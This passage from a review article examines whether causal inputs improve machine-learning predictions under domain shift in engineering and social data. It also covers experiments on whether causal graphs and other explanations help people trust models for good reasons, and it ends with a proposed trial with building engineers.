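| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status | 4 |
| Arguably causal | The causal inputs, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them | Also obesity, diet, physical activity | 17 |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance | 6 |
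| All | Everything in the dataset | | 25 |

For each group, they trained many kinds of model, including tree ensembles and neural networks, and tuned each kind with 50 trials. The main results come from 42,000 trained models.

- **Accuracy.** In all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs were the most accurate both inside and outside the training domains, within the margin of error. The arguably causal inputs also did at least as well as the smaller causal group in every task.
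- **Loss of accuracy in a new domain.** The loss was significantly smaller with all inputs than with causal inputs in seven tasks. The causal inputs lost less only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the most common answer for everyone.
- **Effects as inputs.** Five tasks had anti-causal inputs. Adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy outside the training domain in all five, although in two of the tasks the anti-causal inputs did extremely poorly there on their own.
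- **Specialised methods.** Eight tasks had enough training domains to run methods designed to learn invariant relations, such as invariant risk minimisation. None improved on an ordinary model with the arguably causal inputs.
- **Causal discovery.** The PC algorithm named direct causes in only four of 14 tasks. For unemployment, one of the causes it named was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result.

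On diabetes, the best model was only about one percentage point more accurate outside the training domain than a model that always gave the most common answer. On income, the difference was well over ten points.

Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether a misclassified input could explain the results. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random sets of inputs for each task. The only exceptions were in the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Models for that task did better in a new domain when their inputs left out the skill being tested, such as rounding, although that skill is clearly a cause.

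### How far the result applies to engineering

Nastl and Hardt point out that the result does not contradict the theorem, because data of this kind rarely meet its assumptions. Their causal group also matches direct causes only loosely. Education, for example, probably affects diabetes mostly through diet, weight and medical care. An indirect cause can lose its link to the outcome when any step between them changes, so the theorem does not cover it. The arguably causal group is closer to what the theorem describes, but it still gave no advantage over the full set, and the two groups' losses of accuracy were indistinguishable in 15 of the 16 tasks.

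Engineers often have better measurements than social scientists. Meters and thermometers can record most of the heat flowing into a tank, but no survey records all the causes of unemployment. Physical mechanisms are also more stable than social ones. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching much more in Tennessee than in California. A wall's heat loss obeys the same equation in both states. But replacing a chiller or changing a paint's chemistry would make a causal model out of date.

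Nastl and Hardt offer an explanation that may also hold for many engineering datasets. If the new domain contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best possible predictor in one domain is also the best in the other. A model trained on many offices and a few schools can then serve a town with mostly schools if it has learned both well, and a causal graph adds little.

They also identify cases where causal methods may help, such as predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospitals. Asthma seemed protective in the hospital records only because doctors sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, so the correlation would reverse for patients at home. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates an extreme case of this kind. One input determines the outcome, and another matches the outcome 98 per cent of the time in training but only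 2 per cent in the test. The model with both inputs fell to 14 per cent accuracy, while the model with only the causal input stayed near 85 per cent.

### Later work on when causes help

Studies since 2024 have mostly explained the negative result. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes a network that uses only direct causes to predict outcomes for intensive-care patients. The network did even better when the researchers retrained it on every available input. Their tests of generalisation included training on patients admitted before 2014 and testing on later ones. They suggest that the non-causal variables may contain information that the causal ones do not fully capture, as carbon dioxide did in the office.

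Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, examine methods that learn invariant relations from several training domains. The theory behind these methods assumes that the domains together contain every combination of causal and misleading features, which nobody can verify with only a few domains. Vuong and colleagues argue that the methods can also discard causal information while removing whatever differs between domains, and the model then performs worse than one trained in the ordinary way. Averaging several independently trained models helps retain that information.

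In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) examine what causal knowledge adds when an engineer can collect a few outcomes in the new setting. They use a causal graph to list sets of inputs whose relation to the outcome may be the same in the new setting. They fit one model for each set to the plentiful old data, then use the new data to choose among the models or combine them. If none of them works, the method uses a model fitted only to the new data.

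They prove that for linear models this works when the errors of the candidate models in the new setting are far enough apart. The required gap shrinks in proportion to the number of new measurements, and below it no method can reliably use the list. In the office, the gap between the first two models is 3.5 when occupancy rises by two units, but only 0.5 when a sensor reads two units too high. An engineer would therefore need about seven times as many new readings to choose correctly in the second case. Large changes in the causal mechanisms produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful after such changes.

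A linear regression with 10 inputs needs roughly 1,000 new measurements to get within 0.01 of the best possible squared error, ignoring constant factors. In favourable cases, a good list of candidates reduces that to roughly 10. An engineer who can meter a new building for a month might therefore benefit from a causal graph even if it leaves several questions open.

### Cooling energy in three cities

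Of the engineering studies, *CaberNet* has the fullest comparison. It predicts the next five minutes of air-conditioning energy use from the previous hour of sensor readings. The data come from six floors of three commercial buildings, one each in northern, central and southern China. The researchers tested on each floor in turn after training on the other five. The table gives the squared error as a share of the squared energy use, averaged over the two floors in each city.

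| Method | North | Central | South | All six floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a standard network for sequences | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.236 |
| LSTM with inputs chosen by a causal graph | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.242 |
| Shift-GRU, which corrects for time lags | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.231 |
| CaberNet without its causal penalties | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.206 |
| CaberNet | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.178 |

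CaberNet's average error is 22.9 per cent lower than that of the best competing model, Shift-GRU. It learns a weight for each input and adds penalties that discourage uneven errors across floors and overlap between its internal variables, but it does not use an explicit causal graph to make its predictions. A version without the input weights and penalties achieves about half of the improvement over the plain LSTM. That version differs from the LSTM by weighting each training floor by how variable its data are, which requires no causal knowledge.

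CaberNet also receives the average, spread and quartiles of each floor's energy use, so that it can match the floor's scale. The version without penalties seems to keep this input, which may explain part of its gain. The remaining improvement, from 0.206 to 0.178, comes from the input weights and two penalties together. The penalty on uneven errors is closest to the invariance argument, but the researchers did not test it separately.

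The second row of the table comes closest to testing a causal graph. The researchers used DirectLiNGAM to find a graph, then trained the same LSTM on only the inputs that the graph linked to energy use. On average, this LSTM did slightly worse than the one with all inputs. The graphs were also poor. In four of the six, air-conditioning use affects the outdoor temperature measured for the whole area. With the inputs chosen from one of these four graphs, the LSTM had an error of 0.064 on that floor, almost equal to CaberNet's 0.063, so a physically wrong graph can still lead to a good choice of inputs.

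CaberNet aims to predict from the outcome's Markov blanket, which includes not only its direct causes but also its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. It gives a high weight to light intensity, which the researchers explain as a proxy for the time of day and the building's use. Using such an input is good practice for prediction, for the reasons Zuo and Wang give, but calling it "causal" could mislead a manager who wants to save energy by dimming the lights.

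The climates differ considerably, but the training data always included the other floor of the test building. Holding out both floors would be a harder test.

### Electricity demand one year later

In *Causal Inference in Energy Demand Prediction*, Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues (2025) drew a graph in which the hour and month affect the weather, and all of these affect electricity demand through air conditioning, heating, lighting and daily routines. They used it to build a statistical model of hourly demand in part of the northern Great Plains in the United States. They trained the model on data from September 2023 to August 2024, and its average error was 3.84 per cent over the following year, compared with 3.23 per cent in training.

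Ma and colleagues call this state-of-the-art performance but report no results from other models on the same data. They gave the model the weather that actually occurred, whereas a grid operator would have only a forecast. Conditions changed little, because the test covered one more year in the same region. The test does not show how well the model would predict after a new industry arrived or electric heating spread quickly.

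Their one comparison is between two regressions of demand on temperature and the hour of the day. The first fits demand to temperature and then fits the remainder to the hour, while the second fits both together. Hot hours are also busy hours, so the first regression attributed some of the hour's effect to temperature. Its estimate of the temperature effect was off by 47.8 per cent, and its error in the following year was 12.5 per cent larger than the second's. This is a sound example of confounding, but an ordinary multiple regression, or a tree ensemble with both inputs, would avoid the mistake without a graph.

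### Data centres, room temperatures and thermostat settings

*Predicting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Of Building Energy Saving Retrofits* reports that Zapata Gonzalez and colleagues combined causal discovery with expert knowledge to model data centre operation. On simulated time series, inputs chosen this way gave more robust predictions than inputs chosen by standard machine-learning methods. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of causal knowledge than a comparison of whole networks would. However, a simulation's equations stay the same unless someone changes them, which favours a method that relies on stable mechanisms.

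The same paper does not report how much better Jiang and Kazmi's causal building models performed outside their training conditions, or how much those conditions changed. *CaberNet* groups their work with methods that train only on data resembling the target. If that description is right, the choice of training data may explain some of the improvement. Training a non-causal model on the same data would show how much.

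*CoolShift* (Xiao and Xu, 2025) predicts how a building's cooling demand would change at a different thermostat setting. The method estimates the effect of the setting directly and adds it to a baseline. In tests on simulated buildings, including some unseen in training, it beat three strong non-causal models, one of which was LightGBM. Confounding was probably weak because the simulations varied the inputs almost at random, so the advantage may come from learning the change in demand directly instead of subtracting two separate predictions.

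### What a fair test would need

Nastl and Hardt argue that it is up to advocates of causal methods to supply real datasets where these methods succeed. In engineering, a test would need to use the same model, training data and tuning effort with and without the causal graph. If the graph removes inputs, a third version should remove the same number by an ordinary method, because a smaller model can predict better for reasons unrelated to causes, as Russo and Toni's networks did.

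The change in conditions also has to be real and large enough to matter. An engineer could train a model on a plant's records from before a new operating schedule and test it on the records that follow, or hold out every floor of a building in another climate. Recording exactly what changed would let the engineer test the theory as well as the software. A model based on direct causes should still predict well under new weather or a new schedule, but not after a chiller is replaced. A model that also uses proxies should predict better than the causal model after small changes, but worse once a change to a sensor or control rule alters what the proxy means.

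Testing several sizes of change would show whether the causal model ever predicts better and, if so, how large the change must be. Three buildings are too few, since one unusual building could decide the result. The test should also include a model refitted on a few weeks of data from the new conditions, because many engineers would do that instead of drawing a causal graph.

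## Do causal graphs lead people to trust models for good reasons?

A causal graph could show an engineer that one of a model's inputs, such as the office's carbon dioxide reading, is only a proxy. Only experiments on people can show whether such graphs lead users to accept a model's right answers and question its wrong ones. Experiments have found that causal graphs can help people understand how a model works, but they have not shown that the graphs reliably improve decisions. Other studies have found that explanations can persuade people to trust a faulty model.

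### Stated trust, reliance and warranted trust

Stated trust is the trust people report. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate how strongly they agree with statements about a model, then averaging or adding up the ratings. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a model's answer or putting the model into service, and researchers can count how often it happens. Warranted trust is reliance on a model when it is right but not when it is wrong, so researchers also need to know the correct answers to measure it.

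Suppose a model classifies 100 girders as sound or in need of repair, and gets 80 right. Three inspectors see its answers. An inspector who rejects an answer chooses the other label.

| Inspector | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Girders judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Accepts 81 answers at random | 65 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 69 |
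| Accepts 81 answers after careful checks | 76 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 91 |

The second and third inspectors rely on the model equally often, but only the third inspector's trust is warranted. A simple measure of warranted trust is the acceptance rate for the model's right answers minus the rate for its wrong ones. The difference is about zero for the first two inspectors and 70 percentage points (95 − 25) for the third.

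*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) shows why results for right and wrong answers should be reported separately. Six radiologists judged 36 lung nodules using a model's rating of how likely each was to be malignant. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong about half of them. The radiologists saw only the rating for a third of the cases, the rating and scores for features such as roundness for another third, and all of these plus example images of the features for the rest.

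The fullest explanation made the radiologists' judgments most accurate when the model was right but least accurate when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, their confidence in it also tended to rise with the amount of explanation. An average over all the cases would have hidden this harm. The explanations were not causal, and six people are too few for firm conclusions. The radiologists also saw flat images instead of the three-dimensional scans they normally use, which may have made them easier to sway.

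### Causal explanations in words

Some studies use "causal explanation" to mean a sentence that gives a reason. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 people to predict the decisions of an app that works out whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to the person's gender and weight, how much alcohol they drank, how long they spent drinking and whether their stomach was full. Participants judged 40 cases, seeing the app's answer and a sentence about it after each one, and then judged 40 more without help.

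| Group | Example of the sentence | Correct predictions | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, 43 people | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units | 61.4% | 20.2 |
| Counterfactual, 41 people | With 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit | 63.6% | 26.2 |
| Control, 43 people | John is over the limit | 59.0% | 23.1 |

The trust score is the sum of eight ratings from 1 to 5, so 24 is neutral. The causal group reported significantly less trust than the counterfactual group, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The only significant difference in accuracy was between the counterfactual and control groups.

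These results do not show that causal models reduce trust, because nobody saw a causal graph. The sentence that people trusted most is the kind of answer a structural causal model gives. The "causal" sentence is less informative because it leaves out how much less John would have had to drink.

Warren and colleagues also could not measure warranted trust, because they scored participants by whether they agreed with the app. This treated the app as always right, so participants had no mistakes to notice. Between the first and second halves of the study, people got better at cases that depended on gender or a full stomach, but not at those that depended on weight, units or time. This may matter to engineers, because most engineering quantities, such as load and temperature, are continuous like weight and time.

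### A causal graph compared with SHAP

In *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) tested a program that displays a causal model as a diagram in which the user can set each variable and watch the others change. Eighteen people without machine-learning expertise did one task about house prices and one about diabetes, using a simple version of the diagram for one and SHAP charts with input boxes for the other. The same causal model made the predictions under both displays.

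A typical task was to lower the predicted price of a house from $35,000 to $25,000 with as few and as small changes as possible. Once a user fixes the property tax, any variable that affects the price only through property tax stops having an effect. The diagram shows this by blurring the arrows into property tax. The SHAP charts showed an importance of zero for such variables, but people kept changing them, partly because they suspected indirect effects.

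| Average per person | SHAP | Causal graph | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to variables that had no effect | 5.7 | 3.0 | yes |
| All changes | 12.7 | 10.2 | no |
| Own rating of understanding, out of 7 | 4.3 | 6.1 | yes |
| Own rating of ease of use, out of 7 | 5.1 | 6.0 | yes |

People made about seven useful changes with either display (the second row minus the first). The graph therefore reduced wasted changes but did not help people reach the target in fewer useful ones. They made a fifth fewer changes in total with the graph, but individuals varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. The time they took did not differ significantly either.

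People reported no more trust with the graph than without it. Hoque and Mueller suggest that one session could not overcome people's bad experiences with automated systems. Equal trust may be appropriate, though, since the same model made both sets of predictions.

One participant said that the session had taught them about house prices and that the tool would help them when they bought a house. Nobody had tested whether the causal relations in the graph held for real houses. Three machine-learning researchers who tried the full program saw this risk and advised warning users that a causal relation in the graph might hold only for a particular task or field.

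*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) asked eight experienced players of strategy games to predict the moves of a program that had learned to play one. Some questions came with a causal graph of how the numbers of different units affect one another, and others with SHAP values. The players answered eight of eight questions correctly with the graph and four of eight with SHAP. However, one of the published sample questions asks which type of unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. An arrow in the graph can show this directly, so the test partly measured whether people could read the graph.

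The players also rated their trust in the graphs of single game situations. On average, they gave 4.38 out of 5 for confidence in the program's behaviour, 4.00 for being able to predict it and 4.75 for the reliability of the explanations. Zhang and colleagues report no such ratings for SHAP, so it is unclear from these scores whether the graph increased trust. They describe the evidence as exploratory and say that eight people were too few for statistical comparisons.

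### Diagrams that help newcomers and hinder others

People who use a causal graph at work already have beliefs about the system. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, studied the effect of such beliefs in four experiments with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 1,718 people advised a new student on how to avoid gaining weight. Without help, 88.8 per cent chose the correct answer, a healthy diet. Among those who also saw a causal diagram of what affects body weight, 80.1 per cent did. A written version of the same information had a similar effect.

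Participants in the second experiment were asked how a man with type 2 diabetes could avoid needing insulin. A diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9 to 86.6 per cent among people without the disease. Among people with it, the share fell from 61.5 to 50 per cent, but this group had only 23 people, so the fall could be due to chance.

The third experiment repeated both questions and asked people how confident they were in their answers. The last column of the table is the share of people who were very confident multiplied by their error rate.

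| Question | Diagram | Correct | Very confident | Very confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight, familiar to most people | no | 89.1% | 82.6% | 7.0% |
| Body weight, familiar to most people | yes | 77.4% | 69.5% | 12.6% |
| Diabetes, people without experience of it | no | 66.9% | 41.7% | 5.5% |
| Diabetes, people without experience of it | yes | 86.6% | 68.8% | 4.5% |

On the familiar topic, people became less accurate and less confident, but the share who were very confident and wrong nearly doubled. For people new to diabetes, the diagram increased both accuracy and confidence, and the share who were very confident and wrong did not increase.

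The fourth experiment showed that people can read such diagrams. They correctly answered 81 per cent of questions about invented systems, such as a conveyor belt with coloured switches, but 65.2 per cent of questions about diabetes and retirement savings. The questions may have differed in difficulty, but Zheng and colleagues conclude that people struggle to combine a diagram with what they already know. People also judged their own knowledge poorly. Their ratings of how much they knew about finance were unrelated to their scores on a finance test, and those who thought they knew more about diabetes scored slightly worse on a diabetes test.

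An engineer who has run boilers for 20 years might be like the people advising on weight, and a newly hired one like the people new to diabetes. The comparison is loose, since most people have thought about dieting but few have trained in it. An experienced engineer may also be right to reject a diagram, because graphs from discovery algorithms often have wrong arrows, whereas the researchers based their diagrams on current guidance.

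### The most complete graph may not be the most useful

Researchers who develop causal discovery algorithms seldom test whether people can use the results. In *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg reviewed 234 papers on causal discovery from five major conferences between 2000 and 2022. Of these, 58 per cent judged the algorithm only by its accuracy, for example by the share of true arrows it found. None tested whether a person could do a task better with the output.

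They then asked 598 people to make eight decisions, each with a causal graph of between 2 and 11 variables. In one, an overworked company owner needed to manage time better, and the best option was to hire people and delegate. Every version of the graph included the arrow pointing to the best option, and the larger ones added more correct detail.

| Variables in the graph | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
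|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option chosen | 76% | 75% | 76% | 73% | 71% | 70% |

An algorithm that returned only two of the eleven variables would score badly on the usual measures, but its graph would have helped people most. However, the decline with larger graphs was only six percentage points, and the experiment had no group without a graph. Korshakova and colleagues cite earlier work in which complex diagrams helped no more than no diagram, while simple ones aimed at a particular decision did help.

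In a second experiment with 797 people, participants chose the best option 74 per cent of the time when the graph had a feedback loop, compared with 69 per cent for graphs of the same size without one. Engineers may therefore find a graph that shows a thermostat and a heater affecting each other easier to use than the loop-free version, which has a separate variable for each minute.

A program needs the full causal graph to choose an adjustment set, while an engineer may decide better with a short graph of the few arrows that matter. But if the short graph leaves out the confounders, the engineer can't notice that the full graph is missing one. Software could show the short graph first and let the engineer open the full one before a major decision.

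### Explanations that win trust for a bad model

An explanation can match a model's decisions almost perfectly and still mislead people about the model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model that predicts whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. They made it use race and gender, which law students had said it should not, and ignore earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which the students had said it should use. They wrote the model as a list of readable rules so they could show it to some participants. They also wrote three explanations of it, each a list of rules that agreed with the model in at least 97 per cent of cases.

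Each of 41 law students saw either the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 9.1% |
| An explanation | yes | yes | 10% |
| An explanation | no | no | 70% |
| An explanation | no | yes | 88% |

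Lakkaraju and Bastani told all the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Only about ten students saw each version, but the gap between 9 and 88 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

The explanations could omit race because other recorded facts vary with it. The same could happen in engineering if a model predicted a column's fire resistance from the name of the laboratory that tested it, and each laboratory used a different concrete. An explanation that mentioned only the concrete would match every prediction. A structural engineer might approve the model on that basis, but it would fail on a column from a new laboratory.

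The students' answers depended mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. An engineer who accepts a causal graph because its arrows look familiar, as Naser did with the spalling graphs, is judging it in much the same way. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that causal explanations might solve the problem, but they did not test any. A causal graph of fire and concrete would not show that the model depends on the laboratory's name, and it might even make the misleading explanation look more convincing. Changing only the name and rerunning the model would reveal the dependence.

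Letting people question the model may help. Six more law students used a tool that answers questions such as how the model treats defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

Professional model builders also accept explanations too easily. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a set of income records, a trained model and charts explaining it. Some charts came from SHAP and others from a model that adds up one-variable curves. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the charts at that age. Only four of the 11 questioned it. One noticed the spike, could not explain it, and still decided that it made sense. The data scientists found an average of 2.5 of the study's six problems, but rated their confidence that the explanations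 were reasonable at 5.0 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them scrambled charts, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it just as ready for deployment as those who saw the correct charts. About two thirds of all participants considered it ready. Measuring only confidence would have missed this mistake, which more experienced data scientists were less likely to make.

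Kaur and colleagues also found that some participants trusted the tools because they were public and widely used. Software that draws causal graphs could gain trust in the same way, however good or bad its graphs are.

### Drawing a graph to specify a model

Engineers may gain more from drawing a causal graph than from reading a finished one. *Causal models for specifying requirements in industrial ML-based software* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg worked with Siemens engineers on a detector for electric arcs. An arc is a discharge across a gap in a circuit, and it can start a fire. The detector has to recognise an arc from the current in a direct-current network. If it misses one, people may be hurt, and a false alarm cuts off customers' power.

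Two development engineers, a project manager and two researchers drew the graph in three online workshops, starting from what the engineers knew and some early measurements. An arc changes the current, which a sensor measures with some noise. The load, meaning the equipment connected to the network, also changes the current, and the jump when a machine switches on can look like an arc. The load is a confounder because it also affects how likely an arc is and what it looks like.

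The detector cannot measure the load directly, but different loads leave different high-frequency patterns in the current. From the graph, the group derived four requirements:

- The training data must include realistic sensor noise.
- They must include currents from many different loads.
- They must include the high-frequency disturbances that switching equipment causes.
- The model must take the frequency spectrum of the current as an input.

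Heyn and colleagues, two of whom work at Siemens, report that drawing the graph helped the company's experts explore what they already knew and state it formally. They also value the record it leaves, because each requirement can be traced to an assumption about the system. Anyone installing the detector at a new site can check whether those assumptions still hold. If the site has equipment unlike any load in the training data, the record gives a good reason not to rely on the detector there yet.

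The case study did not measure whether anyone used the graph in this way. Its experiments suggest that the requirements made the detector more accurate and robust. The original training data came from a circuit with a fixed resistor, and the new data added loads that varied as in real networks. More varied data could improve a model without a graph, and engineers might have asked for varied loads anyway. A comparison with a second team that had the same brief but no graph would have shown how much the graph contributed.

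### A trial with practising engineers

None of these experiments measured how well engineers who design or run physical systems judge a model's advice when they have a causal graph. The Siemens engineers drew a graph, but there was no comparison group. In the test of CausalTrace, the assistant for factory operators, three manufacturing experts scored written answers but did not have to act on them.

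A trial could give building engineers recommendations for simulated offices, such as a predicted saving from better insulation or the extra heat that taller storeys would need. Simulating each building before and after the change would give the true effect. Each engineer would accept or reject 24 recommendations, 16 right and 8 wrong. The wrong ones should come from models with realistic faults. One model might have learned from homes whose owners chose to insulate them, without data on the owners' income. Another might predict the effect of taller storeys without enlarging the walls.

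The researchers would assign the engineers at random to one of four groups, and all groups would see the same recommendations:

1. the recommendation alone;
2. the recommendation and a SHAP chart of the prediction behind it;
3. the recommendation and a correct causal graph;
4. the recommendation and a causal graph with a plausible mistake, such as a missing arrow from storey height to wall area.

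The fourth group is needed because engineers seldom have a graph they know is correct. The mistakes in that group's graph should make some of the wrong recommendations look justified, as a mistaken graph would in practice.

The main result would be each engineer's acceptance rate for right recommendations minus the rate for wrong ones. If this difference varies between engineers with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 44 engineers in each group, or 176 in all, would give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 15 points between two groups. The researchers should also record the time each decision takes and the engineers' stated trust, to see whether trust rises and falls with the main result. A larger trial could compare engineers who work on such buildings every day with engineers from other fields, since the experiments on weight and diabetes suggest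 that familiarity may reverse the effect.

If a correct graph raised the acceptance of right and wrong recommendations equally, it would increase engineers' trust without helping them tell which recommendations were right. If the difference between the two acceptance rates grew in the third group but shrank in the fourth, the benefit would depend on the graph's accuracy. If engineers in the fourth group noticed the mistakes and rejected the recommendations that relied on them, that would support Chen and colleagues' argument that a graph lets designers test a model against their own experience.

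Mistakes in a simulation have no real consequences for the participants, so engineers may check less carefully than they would at work. A second stage could take place in working buildings, with the graph shown on the control screen in a randomly chosen half of them. The researchers would log which recommendations the operators accepted or rejected. Where possible, they would also try some of the rejected ones to find out which had been right.
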